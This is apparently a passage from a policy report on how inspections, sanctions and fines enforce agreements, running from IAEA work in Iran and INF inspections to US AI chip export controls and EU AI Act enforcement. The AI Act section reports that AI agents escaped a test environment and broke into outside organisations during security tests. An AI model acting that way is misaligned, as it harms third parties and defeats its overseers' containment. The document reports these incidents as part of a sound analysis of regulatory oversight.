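The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying with the agreement, but the United States left it in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept complying at first, then cut back as the sanctions tightened. The Iranian government maintains that the agreement allowed this response to the American withdrawal, according to IRNA's *Iran submits note to IAEA after reports to Board of Governors*. Whether or not it did, the withdrawal removed most of the benefit Iran got from complying. A voluntary regime can fail in this way even if its inspectors make no mistakes.

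By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent used in weapons. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that this was enough for ten weapons if enriched further. At 60 percent, the stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, just over ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. A year earlier, American officials had estimated that Iran could make enough material for its first bomb in one or two weeks. Building a working weapon would take longer, but even if the IAEA met its one-month detection goal, its warning could come after Iran had the material.

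On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the IAEA then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026). Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

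In September 2025, IAEA head Rafael Grossi announced an understanding with Iran on how inspections would resume, including reports on the sites the attacks had hit (IAEA, 2025). Later that month, the old UN sanctions came back into force. According to JNS's *IAEA*, by February 2026 Iran had let inspectors visit each undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant, but none of the damaged ones.

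The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. After a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. The United States then resumed its attacks, accusing Iran of breaking the agreement over the Strait of Hormuz. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that, as of 19 November, Iran still had not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025. The IAEA, which aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material within one month, had by then been unable to check those sites for 17 months.

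In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against and could veto any new sanctions, so observers considered the referral largely symbolic, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The same procedure led to sanctions after 2006, when the permanent members were willing to act together.

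The strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb. In October 2026 Grossi told the Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities since June 2025 (Boston 25 News, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes*, 2026). But satellites are much better at detecting building work than at finding containers of uranium in a tunnel. The IAEA estimated in March that just over 200 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium were still at Isfahan, though it has not been able to verify where any of the stockpile is.

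The threat of force helped inspectors get into Iraq, but the use of force against Iran gave its government a reason to keep them out. Iran's nuclear chief argued in November that the UN nuclear agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). This may be partly an excuse, because Iran had restricted monitoring for years before the attacks. But Iran may also really fear that an inspector's report on what survived would help someone plan another strike.

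### Resident inspectors at missile factories

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe this arrangement in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Votkinsk also built a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so satellites alone could not have shown which missile was leaving the factory.

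By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. Each government received its own inspectors' findings directly and could respond without asking an international board, for example by keeping its own missiles. This made it simpler to act on the findings than it was with Iraq and Iran. Both sides also wanted the treaty, so inspections don't fully explain its success.

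The inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and left the treaty in 2019. This sequence suggests that inspections deterred cheating while they lasted. But permanently monitoring one factory does little to prevent production elsewhere, and a permanent team at Votkinsk would probably not have seen this missile, which another company had developed.

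Even well-established inspections between powerful states can stop quickly. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections under New START, a later treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in August 2022. The following February it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would stay within the limits, but they could no longer check each other's warheads on site.

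### Who does the inspecting

The INF arrangement, in which the two parties inspected each other, was typical of bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, and inspectors came from an international organisation in 4.9 percent. In multilateral treaties, inspectors came from an international organisation in 47.4 percent of cases.

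Treaties with many members use international inspectorates mainly because mutual inspections would be impractical. Two states can easily agree on a schedule of visits to each other, but if each of 190 states inspected all the others, they would have to arrange visits for 35,910 pairs of inspector and host. An international inspectorate is also harder to dismiss as an enemy's tool, although Iran has tried to do so. But it takes more steps to punish a violation once inspectors find it.

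International inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that send back data, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Bilateral treaties relied more on each side's own satellites. The database's ten clauses forbidding interference with such surveillance and its seven bans on concealment are all in bilateral treaties.

These figures describe how governments wrote their treaties, so they can't show which kind of inspector deters better. Two rivals with thousands of warheads will design a different treaty than 190 states, most of which never wanted a bomb. Any difference in compliance rates between the two treaties would mainly reflect differences between the states that signed them.

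### The challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its inspectorate one of the strongest powers in arms control. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state cannot refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The governing council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so. On paper, then, no single state can shield a violator, as a permanent member of the Security Council can with its veto.

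There is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued for requesting one after an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018, and called the step "uncharted territory". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, has investigated in Syria through other procedures.

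An unused power may still deter, but this one did not deter Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and had given up its declared stockpile by 2014. The OPCW later blamed the government for two sarin attacks in 2017, according to *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The government had therefore either hidden some sarin or made more.

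Much of the truth about Syria's chemical weapons came out only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In January 2026, inspectors from the OPCW (2026) visited a military base with the new authorities' help to examine undeclared items that the organisation thought might include chemical weapons. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that in May a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at other sites. Inspectors had worked in Syria for years before Assad fell, but they needed a government that wanted to help them.

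Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia. This can't be the full explanation, because no state has requested one against an unprotected suspect either. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal its intelligence, and it risks a demand to inspect its own sites in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared. The accuser takes all these risks, while every other member shares the benefit.

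### Sanctions before a programme starts

Pakistan and North Korea both built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that such cases give a misleading impression of how well sanctions work. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries that acquired the technology to make bomb material without accepting full safeguards. Governments that depended on the United States for trade, aid or protection could now see in advance what they stood to lose by starting a weapons programme.

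Miller found that after this change, the states most dependent on the United States were deterred from starting programmes. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with less to lose, so the sanctions that governments imposed usually failed. South Korea and Taiwan had begun earlier, when the risk was less clear, and both gave way under American pressure. Looking only at imposed sanctions leaves out the cases where the threat of them was enough, the same problem as in the study of crises that military bases had not prevented.

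This is better evidence than a list of failed sanctions, but dependence on the United States is not random. Many of the states that rely on it are allies it has promised to defend, so they have less need for a bomb. More states were also joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same years. These other causes probably explain some of the restraint that Miller attributes to sanctions.

Pakistan shows how a threat loses credibility. The United States cut off aid in 1979, restored it when Washington needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The laws behind the cutoffs were meant to commit the government to punish, but a president who can waive the penalty may do so as soon as something else seems more urgent.

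Sanctions can restrain a programme that has already started. Those imposed on Iran after 2006 helped bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement, but only alongside an offer to lift them and let Iran keep some uranium enrichment.

### Do most states need to be forced to comply?

In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that people arguing about sanctions overlooked the usual reasons states break treaties. They thought states generally mean to keep their agreements, because they helped to write them and find it easier to follow settled rules than to weigh their interests again each time. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change a country's practices. They recommended managing these problems through open reporting, help with compliance and ways to settle disputes.

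Russia and the United States both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of 2012 for destroying their declared stockpiles. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Safely burning or neutralising tens of thousands of tonnes of poison is slow and expensive, and sanctions would not have made it much faster.

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance with treaties was often high and enforcement rare. But they argued that many treaties are shallow, meaning that they require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. Deeper treaties, in their view, create stronger temptations to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

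Suppose a state that cheats faces a 20 percent chance of a penalty of 50, so the expected penalty is 10. If a treaty requires it to scrap obsolete missiles, it might gain only 2 by cheating, so it complies. If a treaty covers its best missiles, it might gain 30 by cheating, and the same enforcement fails to deter it. An observer who had seen only the first treaty would conclude that the inspectorate was strong enough, or even unnecessary.

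The arms-control record supports Downs and his colleagues' side of the argument on the most dangerous violations. The INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both demanded a great deal, but only the INF Treaty had intrusive inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Neither Iraq's hidden enrichment nor Syria's hidden sarin came from a misunderstanding or a shortage of funds.

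These famous cases, though, are as biased a sample as the histories of peacekeeping, because they leave out the many small states that filed a declaration late and then corrected it. Chayes and Chayes are probably right about those states, and treating every late declaration as cheating would waste inspectors' time and goodwill. But a state determined to cheat also files late and blames the paperwork, so inspectors have to find out what, if anything, a state is hiding before it is clear whether patience or pressure is the right response.

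## How US export controls on AI chips have been enforced

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule and can penalise foreign as well as American companies, but its enforcement unit had only 299 positions in July 2026. The controls are therefore an ongoing test of a strong rule with limited enforcement, although there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without them.

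### What the rule covers

BIS has rewritten the rule as buyers and sellers found ways around it. The first version set its limits partly by how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so a seller could comply by slowing the connection. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with limits on processing power, including processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

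The controls restricted shipments of advanced chips but not remote use, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, so Chinese companies could still rent the chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

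Before that date, a Chinese company could train a model on rented chips in Malaysia without breaking the rule, so its access to those chips is evidence of a gap in the rule, not necessarily of weak enforcement.

### The agency's capacity

BIS's head, Kessler, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that the bureau's enforcement officials have more cases and leads than they can handle. He said the enforcement unit has $122 million in funding and 25 staff overseas. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, though the two counts may not cover the same jobs. The president has asked Congress for $301 million, which would pay for 669 positions, 65 of them overseas. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs and had last done bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016.

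The November rule shifts some of the enforcement work to companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. This gives a small agency more information, but the companies doing the checking also profit from the sale. Gujarat's auditors had a similar conflict of interest when the plants they inspected paid them.

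Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). The enforcement unit's past results support him. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) reported that the unit received $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But income from fines is a poor measure of deterrence, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect nothing.

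### How many chips get through

Nobody keeps a record of successful smuggling, so the estimates are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. An estimate that imprecise can't show whether smuggling rose or fell after a change in enforcement, unless smuggling changed enormously.

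If the allegations are true, court cases give a minimum for the scale of smuggling. Two cases described below together involve at least $810 million worth of servers. ARI's *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026), from an advocacy group that wants more money for enforcement, puts the value of the chips in smuggling cases at "billions of dollars". Such totals can overstate how much reached China, because the servers a suspected smuggler ordered can be worth several times as much as those that prosecutors say arrived there.

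### The Applied Materials settlement

In September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials, a California company that makes machines for chip factories, that it needed a licence to send certain equipment to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. That December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which names organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American goods. Applied Materials applied for licences, but while it waited it began shipping partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, where it finished them and sent them on to SMIC.

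In February 2026 the company admitted the violations and agreed to pay about $252 million. Published accounts of the case disagree on the number of shipments and their value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) explains the difference:

| | Violations | Value of goods |
|---|---|---|
| Completed shipments, March 2021 to June 2022 | 54 | $118,450,150 |
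| Attempted shipments, November 2020 and July 2022 | 2 | $7,800,000 |
| Total | 56 | $126,250,150 |

Mondaq (2026) gives only the completed shipments, but BIS based the penalty on all 56 violations. The fine was $252,500,300, exactly twice their total value and the most the law allowed.

The case shows what the agency behind the October 2022 rule can do to a large company that breaks its licensing rules. The shipments ended before that rule began, so they aren't evidence of how well it deters. The fine was about 1 percent of the company's 2022 revenue. Applied Materials had estimated that losing its sales of these machines to SMIC would reduce its annual revenue by $112 million to $150 million, and that losing all of SMIC's business would reduce it by more than $1 billion.

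BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the law. The company's trade specialists thought that enough work in South Korea would make the machines foreign products outside BIS's control. A heavier fine does little to deter a company that believes it is obeying the rule, although a company with so much to lose may be too ready to believe a convenient interpretation.

### When breaking the rule pays

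BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, or about $374,000 if that is more. Suppose a company makes a 40 percent profit on its illegal sales and keeps the profit even if BIS fines it. Becker's condition then becomes:

breaking the rule pays when 40% of the value > chance of penalty × 200% of the value

A company that makes a $40 million profit on $100 million of illegal sales, and faces a maximum fine of $200 million, comes out ahead on average if the chance of that fine is below 20 percent. At a 10 percent chance, the expected fine is $20 million and the company gains $20 million. At 30 percent, the expected fine is $60 million and the company loses $20 million.

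The 40 percent margin is an assumption and does not come from Applied Materials' accounts. At a 20 percent margin, breaking the rule pays only when the chance of a penalty is below 10 percent. Other assumptions matter too:

| Penalty on $100 million of illegal sales | Breaking the rule pays when the chance of penalty is below |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine, paid at once | 20% |
| Maximum fine, paid four years later | 29% |
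| Fine equal to 53% of the value | 76% |
| Maximum fine, plus a 4% risk of an export ban costing $5 billion | 10% |

The second row assumes the company discounts future losses by 10 percent a year, so a $200 million fine in four years is equivalent to about $137 million today. Applied Materials paid nearly five years after its first completed shipment. BIS's enforcement chief supports extending the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. A longer limit would make a penalty more likely in slow investigations, but some of those penalties would arrive even later.

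The third row uses the $1.5 million fine that Exyte, a German engineering company, paid in January 2026 over goods worth about $2.85 million. Exyte had reported the violations itself. Most companies that settle with BIS pay less than the maximum, often much less, according to Mondaq. Lower fines for companies that report their own violations make sense if they reveal cases BIS would otherwise miss, but they weaken the threat if BIS would have found the violations anyway.

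A large exporter can lose far more than the fine, as the invented figures in the last row illustrate. BIS suspended a three-year export ban on Applied Materials on condition that the company pays its $252 million fine on time and completes two audits. About 90 percent of the company's revenue came from outside the United States, so an active ban could do much more damage than the fine. The audits also make new violations harder to hide. In Harrington's terms, BIS has moved the company into the strict group.

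Peters argued that the fines are too low to deter, comparing the $374,000 figure with the roughly $1.2 million per violation that a separate law allows for arms exports. Raising the flat figure to that level would affect only transactions worth less than $600,000, because the cap for larger ones is already twice their value. Raising the cap from two to five times the value would do more to deter large shipments. At a 40 percent margin, a violation would then be profitable on average only if the chance of a penalty was below 8 percent. The same calculation applies to any capped fine, including fines on AI developers.

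Criminal liability gives managers a stronger reason to comply because they risk prison themselves, whereas a company can weigh a fine against its profits and its shareholders bear the loss. The threat of prison also matters more for smugglers who trade through small companies, which can close before they pay a fine. It deters less when the suspects live abroad and expect to stay beyond the reach of US authorities.

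### The criminal cases

In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against three men connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. According to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and diverted at least $510 million worth to China. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* (2026) gives $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers, but that appears to be the value of all the orders. Prosecutors also allege that people involved deceived inspectors.

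Super Micro is not a defendant and says it was a victim of the alleged scheme. One of its co-founders has pleaded not guilty. A contractor pleaded guilty to four counts, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October.

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of another California technology company. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants in five US prosecutions, including the Super Micro case. Some defendants had pleaded guilty, but in one case a judge had excluded key evidence. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine other people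 in August and allege that 74 of 130 advanced servers entered China.

These prosecutions show that investigators can detect large schemes, but counts of detected violations do not measure deterrence. Kessler told Congress that companies used to treat export controls as a cost of doing business and that this had changed dramatically, citing the rise in BIS's penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase shows stronger follow-through, but not that companies now break the rule less often. If the Super Micro allegations are true, the controls failed to deter a very large violation, although we cannot infer from one case how many others they prevented.

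### Slow decisions and changing policy

BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, in 2024. Its agents inspected the company's operations with Singaporean police in June 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it that month. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other departments had supported the listing for months, according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026).

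Megaspeed's listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not allege that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against it. BIS may have had good reason to wait, such as avoiding disruption to the criminal investigation, but other companies could not tell whether it was investigating carefully or was reluctant to act.

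The government has also changed its mind about what companies may sell. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and withdrew it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, and in July it said it would grant those licences. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the sales.

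These reversals could weaken deterrence. A company that expects a ban to end soon has less reason to invest in compliance, and a smuggler may doubt that prosecutors will pursue sales that have since become legal. The United States similarly undermined its threats to Pakistan when it restored aid it had cut off over the nuclear programme. But legal sales make smuggling less profitable, because fewer buyers will pay extra for a smuggled chip when they can buy one openly. Relaxing the rule could therefore reduce violations while sending more computing power to China, so the number of violations is a poor measure of whether the policy achieves its aim.

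### More officers and chip location checks

More officers abroad would let BIS visit more data centres and return to them without warning. Software could help it decide which sites to visit. In 2025 members of Congress introduced a bill to require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that stops replying could be broken, switched off or in China, so someone would still have to check in person. Governments could use similar checks to monitor a treaty, but the checks would not reveal who was renting a chip that had stayed in its permitted location.

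BIS could also measure deterrence better if it chose some of its visits at random. If it checked 200 randomly chosen past deliveries and could not account for the servers in ten of them, it could estimate that about 5 percent of deliveries had gone missing, give or take three percentage points. Repeating this each year would show whether that share was falling, as long as inspectors could reliably tell whether the right servers were there. BIS could still use the remaining visits for the most suspicious buyers, since the Gujarat trial suggests that choosing every target at random would waste much of the inspectors' time.

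## How rules on AI developers are being enforced

Export controls limit which chips AI developers can buy, while the European Union's AI Act limits what they may do with the models they build. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to penalise companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control.

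### What the European Union can do

A department of the Commission called the AI Office enforces these rules. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code.
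3. It can order a company to comply or to reduce a risk. In the extreme case it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 percent, or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access. Mondaq gives the full 3 percent for these refusals, which matches Article 101 of the Act. Under a 1 percent limit, a developer with $40 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to $400 million for refusing to answer, but up to $1.2 billion if its answer revealed a serious breach.

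A company under scrutiny can also offer commitments to reduce a risk. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter without a fine.

### A small office with strong powers

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Other reports put the safety team at 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) or, citing an official answer, at more than 40 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the office was adding 38 people, but those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget (Soares, 2026).

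Whether this is a token presence depends on how many companies the office tries to watch. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, estimated that about 35 people work on enforcement. That is enough for one official per company if they split their time equally among 35 companies, or seven per company if they concentrate on the five with the most capable models. Touzet recommends concentrating, and the policing trials would suggest the same.

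A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and employees of AI companies can report violations anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. Until those facilities are ready, the office will rely heavily on what developers tell it.

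### The first requests

Two incidents gave the office an early test. In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler represents AI providers and may have seen the requests himself. The later date may be when the requests were announced, since Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

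According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the EU AI Office asked leading developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they respond to the evaluators' recommendations. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office.

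In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

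On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not yet penalised either company over the incidents.

The Commission may also lack the authority to do so. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and lawyers dispute whether that exemption covers models that break out of a test. But the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks that arise during development, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess those risks. If the Commission loses that argument,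 a larger staff and heavier fines would not help it police models before release.

### Dialogue or early penalties

The European Commission calls informal talks with developers about compliance "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Virkkunen said some developers had received no security request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This rewards cooperation, but companies may not risk a fine for misleading the Commission in informal talks, as they do when they answer a formal request.

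Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups sent a letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. They argued that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. Touzet said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November another group called on the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of its powers. The group also wanted the EU to check what developers report about their computing power and test results.

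Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid combines the two positions. Talking to developers first makes sense while the rules are new, because some will have misunderstood them, as long as regulators penalize those that refuse to comply.

If developers react like the plants in the US water-pollution study, a fine on one could deter the others. A very small fine could lead to more violations, just as a small fine for late pick-up led more parents to arrive late at the day-care centres in Haifa.

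Other EU digital laws show that four months without a fine is not unusual:

| Law | Duties began to apply | First large fine | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | May 2018 | January 2019, Google, €50 million | 8 months |
| Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | April 2025, Apple (€500 million) and Meta (€200 million) | 13 months |
| Digital Services Act, largest platforms | August 2023 | December 2025, X, €120 million | 27 months |

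Christoph argues that the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content on online platforms, affected companies well before the first fine. The European Commission opened a case against X within months, and he says other platforms then took the law more seriously, but he offers no measurements. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how large platforms favour their own services. By mid-September, according to etailment, Google had changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services. This suggests that a large company will change its product under pressure, though it is easier to link a fine to a visible change on a website than to safer research inside an AI laboratory.

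Data-protection enforcement slowed partly because it was split among national authorities, some of which were short of staff. The Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules on models, which avoids that problem but puts all the political pressure on one institution. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A developer that expects the Commission to give in to such threats has less reason to fear its fines.

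### When an early release pays

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in turnover could release a model six months before it finishes the risk assessment that the AI Act requires. The most it could be fined is 3 percent of turnover, or $1.2 billion. If the early release brings in $100 million of profit a month, the developer gains $600 million. By Becker's condition:

early release pays when $600 million > chance of the fine × $1.2 billion

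The release therefore pays if the chance of the maximum fine is below 50 percent. If the profit is $300 million a month, the developer gains $1.8 billion, so the release pays even if the fine is certain.

A regulator that can halt the release changes the result because it can take away part of the developer's gain. Suppose it stops all sales after one month and also imposes the maximum fine. The developer earning $100 million a month keeps $100 million and pays $1.2 billion, for a net loss of $1.1 billion. If it escapes punishment, it gains $600 million. The break-even chance of punishment is therefore 600/(600 + 1,100), or about 35 percent.

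| Sanction | Early release pays below this chance, at $100 million a month | At $300 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine only | 50% | Always pays |
| Fine, and EU sales stop after one month | 45% | Always pays |
| Fine, and all sales stop after one month | 35% | 67% |
| Fine, and all sales stop after one month and stay stopped for six months after the model could have been released legally | 26% | 40% |

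The second row assumes that a quarter of the profit comes from the EU. The Commission can base a fine on worldwide turnover, but it can remove a model only from the EU market, so its power to halt sales deters less than it would if other governments acted too.

A halt also has to come quickly, because a developer stopped after six months has already made its full gain from releasing early. By early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings over the July incidents, although it gained these powers only in August and may act faster in a clearer case.

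The maximum fine is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags behind the current turnover of the fastest-growing companies. If the developer's turnover that year was only $20 billion, the maximum falls to $600 million, and even the smaller gain is worth taking unless the fine is certain. A fine below the maximum would deter even less.

The example leaves out other possible consequences of being caught, such as lost customers and lawsuits, which would lower all these break-even chances. Raising penalties much further might lead honest developers to keep their models out of the EU for fear of being penalized by mistake.

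### State laws and voluntary rules in the United States

The United States has left most binding rules on AI developers to the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an independent audit.

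New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it.

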